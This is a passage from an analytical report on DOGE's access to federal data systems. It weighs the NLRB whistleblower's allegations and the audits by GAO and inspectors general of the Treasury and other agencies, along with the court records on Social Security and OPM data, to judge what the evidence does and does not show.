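Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told NPR that a security chief who didn't know the backstory would assume an attack by China or Russia. Braun meant this as a criticism of DOGE, but it also implies that the technical evidence alone doesn't identify DOGE, and that the case for its involvement depends heavily on the timing and on what Berulis's superiors told him.

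NPR also reported a lead that Berulis had left out of his declaration. He said he had noticed a project called "NxGenBdoorExtract" on the public page of Jordan Wick, a DOGE engineer, on the code-sharing site GitHub. "Bdoor" could stand for "backdoor," and since the board had NxGen built for its own use, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for an outsider to pick that name. But Wick made the project private before Berulis could look at it, and he didn't respond to NPR's questions. NPR couldn't recover the code, so the project may have contained a working tool or nothing at all.

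The security journalist Brian Krebs made the other outside check. Berulis had found records of three downloads of outside code that the board didn't use. One was a program that sends web requests through a large, changing pool of internet addresses, so that a website can't easily block the sender. On April 23, Krebs on Security (2025) traced its description, word for word, to a public program called requests-ip-rotator, which a GitHub user had published about four years earlier. In January 2025, Marko Elez, the DOGE engineer who had briefly held write access at the Treasury, published a modified version with the same description.

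The match makes DOGE's involvement somewhat more likely, because few people would have had a reason to use this program at the board, and Elez, a DOGE engineer, had been working on a version of it weeks before. NPR found that Wick had also bookmarked the original. But anyone can download a public program, and both versions carried the same description. Berulis names the original in his declaration, while Elez had called his version async-ip-rotator. So the match does not show that anyone downloaded Elez's code, let alone that Elez did. Comparing the downloaded files with both versions could show which one was used. The board's download records might show who downloaded it, but Berulis lacked the permissions to see the user.

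The program helps someone collect data from websites that limit requests from any one address. A person with full control of the board's cloud would hardly need it to copy the board's own database, though they might have wanted it for another task.

Some press coverage made stronger claims than Berulis's sworn declaration. In an earlier article, of April 21, Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Berulis and his colleagues had determined that one of the new accounts moved the 10 gigabytes. In the declaration, Berulis doesn't attribute the transfer to any account. NPR wrote that requests to the internet's address-lookup system had risen to 1,000 times the normal number, which suggested that someone was hiding the stolen data inside those requests. Berulis swore to an increase of "an order of magnitude," or roughly ten times. Hiding data this way is usually slow, so it would be a strange choice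 for moving 10 gigabytes in the hour or so that Krebs gives for the spike.

Berulis told Krebs that Microsoft, which runs the cloud service, could probably see more than the board could. He was preparing to ask the company about the accounts when the board restricted his administrative access. The board took the same privileges away from his IT colleagues on the day NPR's story came out. Berulis left the agency on April 29.

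### The board's denial and GAO's audit

The board's acting press secretary, Tim Bearese, told NPR that DOGE had neither requested nor received access to the board's systems. He said the board had investigated Berulis's concerns and "determined that no breach of agency systems occurred." In the statements NPR quoted, Bearese didn't explain how the board had ruled out a breach if the logs were missing. The conclusion conflicts with the view that Berulis attributes to the board's chief information officer.

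An email to all staff on April 16 repeated that the board had had no earlier "official" contact with DOGE, Krebs reported. The same day, DOGE representatives came to the headquarters for a meeting, and the board's leaders announced that two of them would work there, according to WBHM's *DOGE assigns staffers to work at agency*. Board officials later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the DOGE Service had first contacted them on April 15, the day after Berulis signed his declaration.

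The word "official" allows for an informal visit in March, but Bearese's denial rules out the accounts Berulis describes. Whether DOGE staff entered the building around March 3 should be easy to settle, because an investigator could check visitor records and question the colleagues Berulis names without needing the missing cloud logs.

GAO didn't try to settle the dispute. Its *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems*, published on April 28, 2026, covers only the period from April 16 to July 25, 2025, when two General Services Administration employees were on loan to the board as its DOGE team. GAO left out everything earlier to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's inspector general.

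Both employees asked for access to all seven of the board's human resources systems, and the board approved each of them for two. NxGen was not one of the seven. The board granted one employee sweeping rights, including the ability to both submit and approve pay-related actions. Unless the software blocked people from approving their own requests, this would have violated separation of duties. But board officials said the two never picked up their laptops or activated their accounts, and GAO found no sign-ins.

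*Wired* drew attention in July 2026 to GAO's footnotes about deleted accounts. According to the excerpt in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), the magazine took the deletion to mean that the records of what DOGE members had accessed, and when, no longer existed. GAO's own wording is narrower, because each employee had two kinds of account:

- Accounts on the individual personnel systems. The board deleted these in August 2025, after the loan had ended and before GAO asked to see the systems. GAO therefore couldn't verify how much access the board had really granted, and had to rely on the board's paperwork and interviews.
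- A main network account, which the employee had to use to reach the other systems. The board kept these. GAO checked their sign-in logs and found that neither employee had logged in.

GAO no longer had evidence of what the two people could have done through these accounts, but it had good evidence that they did nothing. Closing the accounts of people who have left is normal practice, although the board could have kept a copy of the permissions during GAO's audit. Neither kind of account is known to be connected to the accounts that Berulis said somebody created and deleted in March.

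The clean audit covered April to July, so it can't clear anyone of something that allegedly happened in March. *Wired* was right about these dates, which commentators on the other side mostly passed over. In *Months of DOGE Panic, Zero Evidence* (2026), RedState presented the audit as undercutting the breach story, and wrote that none of what Berulis alleged appeared to have happened "during the period auditors were able to verify." That is true, but it has almost no bearing on his allegations, because he had sworn his declaration two days before that period began.

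### The inspector general's investigation

Gerry Connolly, then the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, asked the inspectors general of the board and the Labor Department to investigate, according to WBHM's *Top House Democrat says DOGE data access at NLRB*. By May 2025 the board's inspector general had opened a case. WBHM's *Labor watchdog opens investigation into DOGE whistleblower claims after NPR reporting* says the news site FedScoop learned of it when the board refused to release records because they were part of an open investigation. *Wired* described the investigation as ongoing in July 2026, 15 months after the declaration.

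Alexander Muse, who runs the @amuse account on X, claimed that the inspector general had already rejected Berulis's complaint. He relied on the NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026. The office wrote there that it had closed a case about an unnamed "senior Government employee" who wanted to make a protected disclosure but had no reasonable belief that he was reporting a violation.

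This is probably someone other than Berulis. His spokesman, Kel McClanahan, told *Wired*'s Vittoria Elliott that Berulis had spoken to the office between April and July 2025, before the reporting period began (*He Blew the Whistle on DOGE. Then His Brakes Were Cut*). More importantly, GAO wrote four weeks after the period ended that the inspector general was still investigating Berulis's allegations.

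The inspector general's routine security audit supports what Berulis wrote about unreviewed accounts and thin monitoring. Outside auditors rated the board's security program "effective" overall in August 2025, but found weaknesses in how it managed access and responded to incidents, according to the NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2025). They told the board to review all its privileged accounts every year and to bring its logging up to the federal standard. It had done neither by the end of March 2026. The findings also make it more plausible that some of the gaps Berulis found came from a poor setup rather than a cover-up, though a poor setup doesn't easily explain why login rules that had stood for a year suddenly changed.

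The inspector general's office, which is doing the investigation, is small and may get smaller. In December 2025 the board accepted a $600,000 cut to the office's $2.3 million budget request for 2027. The inspector general, Ruth Blevins, objected that she could not maintain sufficient oversight with the cut.

### The lawsuit against Musk

On the evening of April 19, 2025, Musk shared a post on X that said DOGE had been "cleared," and added, "Filing a deliberately false whistleblower claim is a serious crime." Many replies called for Berulis's prosecution or worse. The next day, Berulis ran into a stop sign near his home because his car wouldn't slow down, and found that someone had cut the brake lines. According to the police report Elliott saw, a mechanic found that someone had also removed an airbag sensor and spliced the wires so that the car wouldn't detect that it was missing. The police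 found fingerprints but no suspect, and the case is inactive.

Berulis sued Musk on April 17, 2026, without a lawyer. He alleges defamation and infliction of emotional distress, and wants a court to order Musk to remove the post and pay more than $75,000, according to Yona in *Musk, DOGE, and the Whistleblower's Lawsuit Over Cut Brakes*. His claim that the post led to the sabotage will be hard to prove. The crash came less than a day after the post, when he had lived at his address for only about three months. The note on his door suggests that somebody hostile already knew where he lived almost two weeks before Musk's post.

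For months Berulis couldn't deliver the court papers to Musk. In November 2026, Judge Rudolph Contreras gave him until December 7 to serve them through two of Musk's lawyers or X's registered agent in Texas, according to Raw Story's *Cybertruck helps blow Elon Musk's cover in hide-and-seek with whisteblower's lawsuit* (2026). The case was still at its first step, and a court could decide it without establishing what happened at the board in March 2025, because a whistleblower can be mistaken without having lied. Berulis told Elliott that he doesn't expect to win, but he hopes the case will reveal how Musk ran DOGE and what Musk was saying about the disclosure at the time.

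## What audits and court records showed, 2025 and 2026

At the Treasury, unlike at the labor board, GAO could examine the weeks in dispute, and the logs were still there.

### The Treasury

GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency: Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) covers access to the payment systems of the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which makes most federal payments, between January 20 and April 11, 2025. The auditors compared the accounts they found with the access managers had approved, and read the accounts' logs. They also studied the bureau's forensic analysis of a laptop and checked the bureau against 14 security controls from federal guidance. For most of the period there was little DOGE access to audit, because a court order kept DOGE out of the payment systems from February 8.

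Two DOGE employees had access before then. GAO calls them A and B, but B's dates and access match those of Marko Elez in the Treasury's sworn statements. B could view, copy and print data in three payment systems, and could see personal information in two of them. He could also read copies of the source code for those two and for a fourth system, which recipients use to withdraw grant money.

On January 31 the bureau mistakenly gave Elez's account the power to create, modify and delete data in the Secure Payment System, where agencies certify their payments. It corrected the error the next day. Officials said Elez first logged in on February 5, during a walkthrough with bureau staff, and GAO found no evidence that he had changed any data. GAO left one control unscored, the one for vetting changes that staff make to systems, because the DOGE team had made none. These findings are fairly strong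 evidence against press reports that he had rewritten payment code. Bessent's assurance on February 6 that DOGE could change nothing was true by then, but he did not mention the previous week's error.

Officials told GAO that the error happened because an administrator was confused by the access request. But whoever filed the request had switched it back and forth between read-only and read/write, and the last entry before approval was for read/write. So someone did request write access to a live payment system, even if the managers thought they were approving something less. The bureau had no process for comparing the finished account with what they had approved.

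Elez also got a bureau laptop without signing the bureau's IT security rules. Security officials then let him into the payment systems because they assumed anyone with a laptop had signed. When they found out he hadn't, they asked him to sign, but he resigned that day without doing so. He had not finished his security training either. He also tried to connect a removable drive, but the laptop blocked it. GAO couldn't establish whether the attempt broke the rules because he hadn't answered its questions.

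One lapse did lead to data leaving the Treasury improperly. On January 30, Elez emailed two DOGE staff at the General Services Administration a file listing the names of more than 350 people USAID had just paid and the amounts they received. He did this without approval, and he put the file's password in the same email. The bureau had set its filters mainly to catch personal data going outside the government, so nobody noticed until after he had left. Bureau officials considered the disclosure low-risk because the file held no Social Security numbers, addresses or birth dates.

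GAO knows much less about employee A, who appears to be Tom Krause. He had no account of his own but could ask bureau staff to open any payment system and show him the data. This "over the shoulder" access isn't logged under the viewer's name, so the bureau couldn't list the systems he saw.

The bureau had fully met only five of the 14 controls. Two of the five were collecting audit logs and reviewing them regularly, practices that Schneier and Ottenheimer had feared DOGE would undermine. The bureau did worst on the controls for granting new users access and removing it when they leave, none of which it fully met.

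GAO made six recommendations:

- define how much vetting a person needs before getting broad access to payment data;
- require security and privacy training before that access;
- verify that users have signed the security rules;
- check that the access granted matches the access approved;
- hold exit interviews and get the paperwork signed when people leave suddenly, and do this belatedly for employee B;
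- block unencrypted payment data in outgoing email, or review such messages even when they go to other agencies.

The bureau agreed with the second, fourth and sixth recommendations. It took no clear position on the others, arguing in part that Elez had worked for the Treasury, not the bureau. By September 2026 it had implemented none of the six, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), a later report on other agencies.

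Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026), published on June 8, was milder. It covers access from October 2024 through February 2025. The auditors reviewed 20 users who had gained or lost access and found that the bureau had followed its procedures for 19. The exception was a Treasury employee who received the security rules only after getting access. Judging by the details, this must be Elez. "Generally adequate" is therefore a fair description of the controls on ordinary users, but they failed for Elez, the user the critics were worried about.

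The inspector general attributed the write access to human error and, because Elez never used it, did not count it as a finding. GAO treated the same error as evidence of a missing check. GAO's view is more convincing, since the next person who gets write access by accident may notice and use it. The inspector general was slightly more lenient toward Elez about the email, noting that the bureau's policy was unclear about when names and similar details needed encryption.

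The auditors also tested 158 batches of payments, checking among other things that different people had prepared and certified each one. They judged that the payment controls generally worked, and found no evidence of fraud. But the samples came from December 2024 and mid-February to mid-March 2025, so the tests did not cover the weeks when Elez had access.

Some of the auditors' other findings support DOGE's view that the payment systems needed attention. In two months the bureau had made more than 560,000 payments, worth about $23 billion, with taxpayer numbers that were clearly invalid. Nearly all came from the IRS, and the auditors couldn't say how many were improper. The bureau had also never checked payments in its international system, which dates from 2004, against its database of people who owe the government money. The auditors got the figures by asking the bureau to run queries,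 and did not need accounts that could change payments.

### Social Security

Most of what is public about DOGE's access at the Social Security Administration comes from a lawsuit and from complaints by insiders. In March 2025 a federal court in Maryland issued a temporary order restricting DOGE's access to personal records, and later replaced it with an injunction. On June 6 the Supreme Court lifted the injunction while the case went on, without deciding whether the access was lawful. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, objecting to giving DOGE staff "unfettered access" before anyone had established that they were entitled to it (quoted in Vladeck, *Bonus 203 Correcting the Record*).

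That August, Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that DOGE staff had put a copy of the Numident database in a cloud environment without independent security oversight. Numident holds the information people submit when they apply for a Social Security card, such as their birth date and their parents' names. The agency said that it kept the data in a long-standing environment walled off from the internet and knew of no compromise. This doesn't fully address the complaint, because Borges alleged a risk, not a theft, and a database walled off from the internet can still lack independent monitoring of its users.

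On January 16, 2026, the Justice Department filed a "Notice of Corrections to the Record" in the Maryland case. This was the administration's first acknowledgement that DOGE staff had mishandled Social Security data, according to a news story on a congressman's website, Office of Rep. Larson's *DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing* (2026). The government admitted several things:

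- On March 3, 2025, a DOGE team member emailed an encrypted file to the Department of Homeland Security, copying the DOGE adviser Steve Davis. The agency believes that it held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, in the passage that emptywheel's *Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson Told You So Social Security Edition* (2026) reproduces, but it has been unable to open the file.
- From March 7 to 17, team members shared data through links on Cloudflare, a commercial service that the agency had not approved for storing its data. The agency learned of this only in its recent review. It can't tell what they shared or whether the data is still there.
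- DOGE staff could still reach personal data while the court's temporary order was in force, as Office of Rep. Larson's *Trump administration admits DOGE accessed personal Social Security data* recounts.
- A team member signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with an advocacy group on March 24, 2025. The agency had not seen evidence that the group received any data, according to a statement quoted by AARP, which lobbies for older Americans.

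Law360's *SSA To Court* (2026) reported that in December 2025 the agency had also made two referrals under the Hatch Act, which limits federal employees' political activity. Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026) reported that the agency nevertheless stood by its earlier testimony about its IT safeguards. Its position is hard to accept because staff had bypassed the safeguards for ten days without the agency knowing.

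Vladeck counts six material misrepresentations to the court in 2025 that the Justice Department corrected in the notice. In a letter to the government's lawyers, Democracy Forward (2026), a legal group representing the plaintiffs, listed assurances that it said were untrue, including that DOGE's access had ended by March 24, 2025, and that safeguards kept private servers from connecting to the agency's systems. The Supreme Court had lifted the injunction seven months before the notice.

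Michael Crapo, the Republican chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, also questioned the agency, writing that it did not seem to have followed its access policies consistently. The commissioner, Bisignano (2026), replied on February 10 that protecting personal information was "a top priority."

The notice makes Borges's complaint easier to believe, because the agency had been wrong before about what DOGE was doing. It doesn't confirm the complaint, since emailing a file and sharing links through Cloudflare are not the same as copying Numident to the cloud. In March 2026 the agency's inspector general was investigating a separate allegation that a former DOGE member had taken Social Security data away on a thumb drive. If true, this would be worse than anything the government has admitted, because an agency can close an account but can't do much about a copy someone has taken away.

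### The Office of Personnel Management

Three days after the Supreme Court's order, Judge Denise Cote in New York reached the opposite result in a case about OPM. Two unions and a group of current and former federal workers had sued OPM, the DOGE Service and Musk. Her 99-page ruling, *Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), followed an eight-hour evidence hearing on May 29, according to Lex Lumina (2025), a law firm for the plaintiffs.

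Cote found that OPM had given DOGE staff broad access although nobody had shown a credible need for it. She wrote that in doing so OPM "violated the law and bypassed its established cybersecurity practices" (quoted in Doubleday, 2025, *Judge finds OPM broke law in granting data access to DOGE*). She granted a preliminary injunction and left its scope to a separate order.

This ruling is the clearest support any court gave to the February warnings, although it concerns how DOGE gained access, not what its staff did with the records. It is not entirely independent of those warnings, because the unions' experts included Schneier, who gave sworn evidence in Schneier (2025), *Declaration of Bruce Schneier in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The government also had a technical witness, OPM's chief information officer, Gregory Hogan, who had submitted a declaration in February.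 A preliminary injunction rests on what the plaintiffs are likely to prove, and in April 2026 the unions were asking for a final judgment without a trial. In their brief, posted by the digital rights group EFF (2026), they argued that OPM officials had admitted that DOGE staff didn't need the records.

### The other courts, and the Health and Labor departments

Most of the early orders blocking access did not last. On April 11, the New York court that had shut DOGE out of the Treasury's payment systems let staff back in under conditions. The federal district court in Maryland barred the Education Department and OPM on February 24 from giving the plaintiffs' data to people carrying out the DOGE agenda. It then issued a longer injunction, which an appeals court threw out in August.

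Much of the litigation depended on one exception in the Privacy Act, which lets an agency show a person's record to its own employees if they need it for their work. Judges had to decide whether DOGE staff, some of whom worked for several agencies at once, were employees of the agency whose files they opened, and whether they needed those files. An agency can meet both conditions and still protect the data badly.

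A judge in Washington refused three times to block DOGE's access at the Labor Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), but the case produced the most detailed public list of what DOGE staff could open there. *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, March 31, 2026) draws on the agencies' written answers and their officials' testimony. The court had little information about events after mid-March 2025.

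HHS gave Luke Farritor, a DOGE engineer, administrator access to its grant payment system on his second day. The system holds grantees' Social Security numbers, and HHS normally restricts it to people who need it for their work and have a high clearance. Over the following weeks he got access to eight other sensitive systems and opened two of them. Another team member, Aram Moghaddassi, opened two Medicare systems, one of which holds patients' names, medical notes and diagnosis codes. A third, Kyle Shutt, got access to a portal that holds photographs and health data of unaccompanied migrant children.

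The Labor Department gave Elez access to three systems, including one with employees' Social Security numbers, on February 25, less than three weeks after he resigned from the Treasury. Labor's inspector general kept a database of unemployment claims, including claimants' bank details, under strict controls. On March 20 Trump ordered that the labor secretary and her designees get "unfettered access" to it, and the next day the department gave Elez and Moghaddassi access.

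DOGE staff thus did not open some of these systems. That limits how much data they can have seen through their own accounts, but it also casts doubt on whether each person needed each account. An unused account is still a risk if somebody steals the password.

The court ruled for neither side on the data claims because it found that important facts were still in dispute. It rejected the unions' claim that the DOGE Service had exceeded its legal powers, since they had not identified a specific statutory provision that DOGE violated.

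### What agencies would not tell GAO

GAO's report of September 29, 2026 covers six agencies: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Education Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs. GAO worked on the report for 18 months. It planned to compare each DOGE team's access with the agency's security rules, and depended on the agencies for the records.

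Four agencies reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems used for contracts, grants, personnel and finances. GAO couldn't determine how much access the teams had, including whether members could view personal information or change data. The Small Business Administration and Veterans Affairs, where DOGE had used AI to pick out contracts to cancel, did not say which systems their teams had accessed.

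GAO's *DOGE* summary page suggests that the evidence on safeguards was incomplete. CFPB documented that six team members had received a privacy briefing and four had completed security training, but gave no proof for the rest. The Education Department produced signed security rules for five of its six team members. The SEC had a 2017 background check for one person but would not confirm that the person had passed it.

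*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) describes the agencies' reasons for withholding information. CFPB, Education and the SEC cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. CFPB also cited "an undue burden" and said GAO misunderstood how the executive branch manages its personnel. NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO had no statutory authority to conduct an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, its senior minority-party lawmaker. GAO replied that it had ample authority, and that it had routinely obtained such information from these and other agencies in earlier cybersecurity audits and kept it confidential.

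GAO's reply answers the confidentiality concern fairly well. The lawsuits are a better reason for caution, since a careless answer to an auditor can end up in court. HHS, which was not among the six, took this reasoning further when it declined a GAO request. It was concerned that what it told GAO might not match what it had provided in litigation, according to a letter from Representative Bobby Scott quoted in a Washington Post story in the Daily Herald. Given the corrections in the Social Security case, that concern is a reason for Congress to want both accounts.

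GAO also couldn't confirm which DOGE personnel at the White House had been trained in ethics and records management. *DOGE: Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities*, which GAO published on August 5, 2026, identified 206 DOGE personnel who had held positions in the Executive Office of the President between January 20, 2025 and January 31, 2026. Officials said these people got the same training as everyone else there, but did not provide the training records. This was not security training, though records rules do govern what staff must keep. Nine agencies supplied information on 64 of these people who had also worked for them, and had recorded ethics training for 49 and records management training for 18. Some of the others may have trained at their home agencies.

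Like Congress, a private watchdog group has tried to get information from DOGE. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the dispute over the group's attempt, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid to access DOGE records* (2026).
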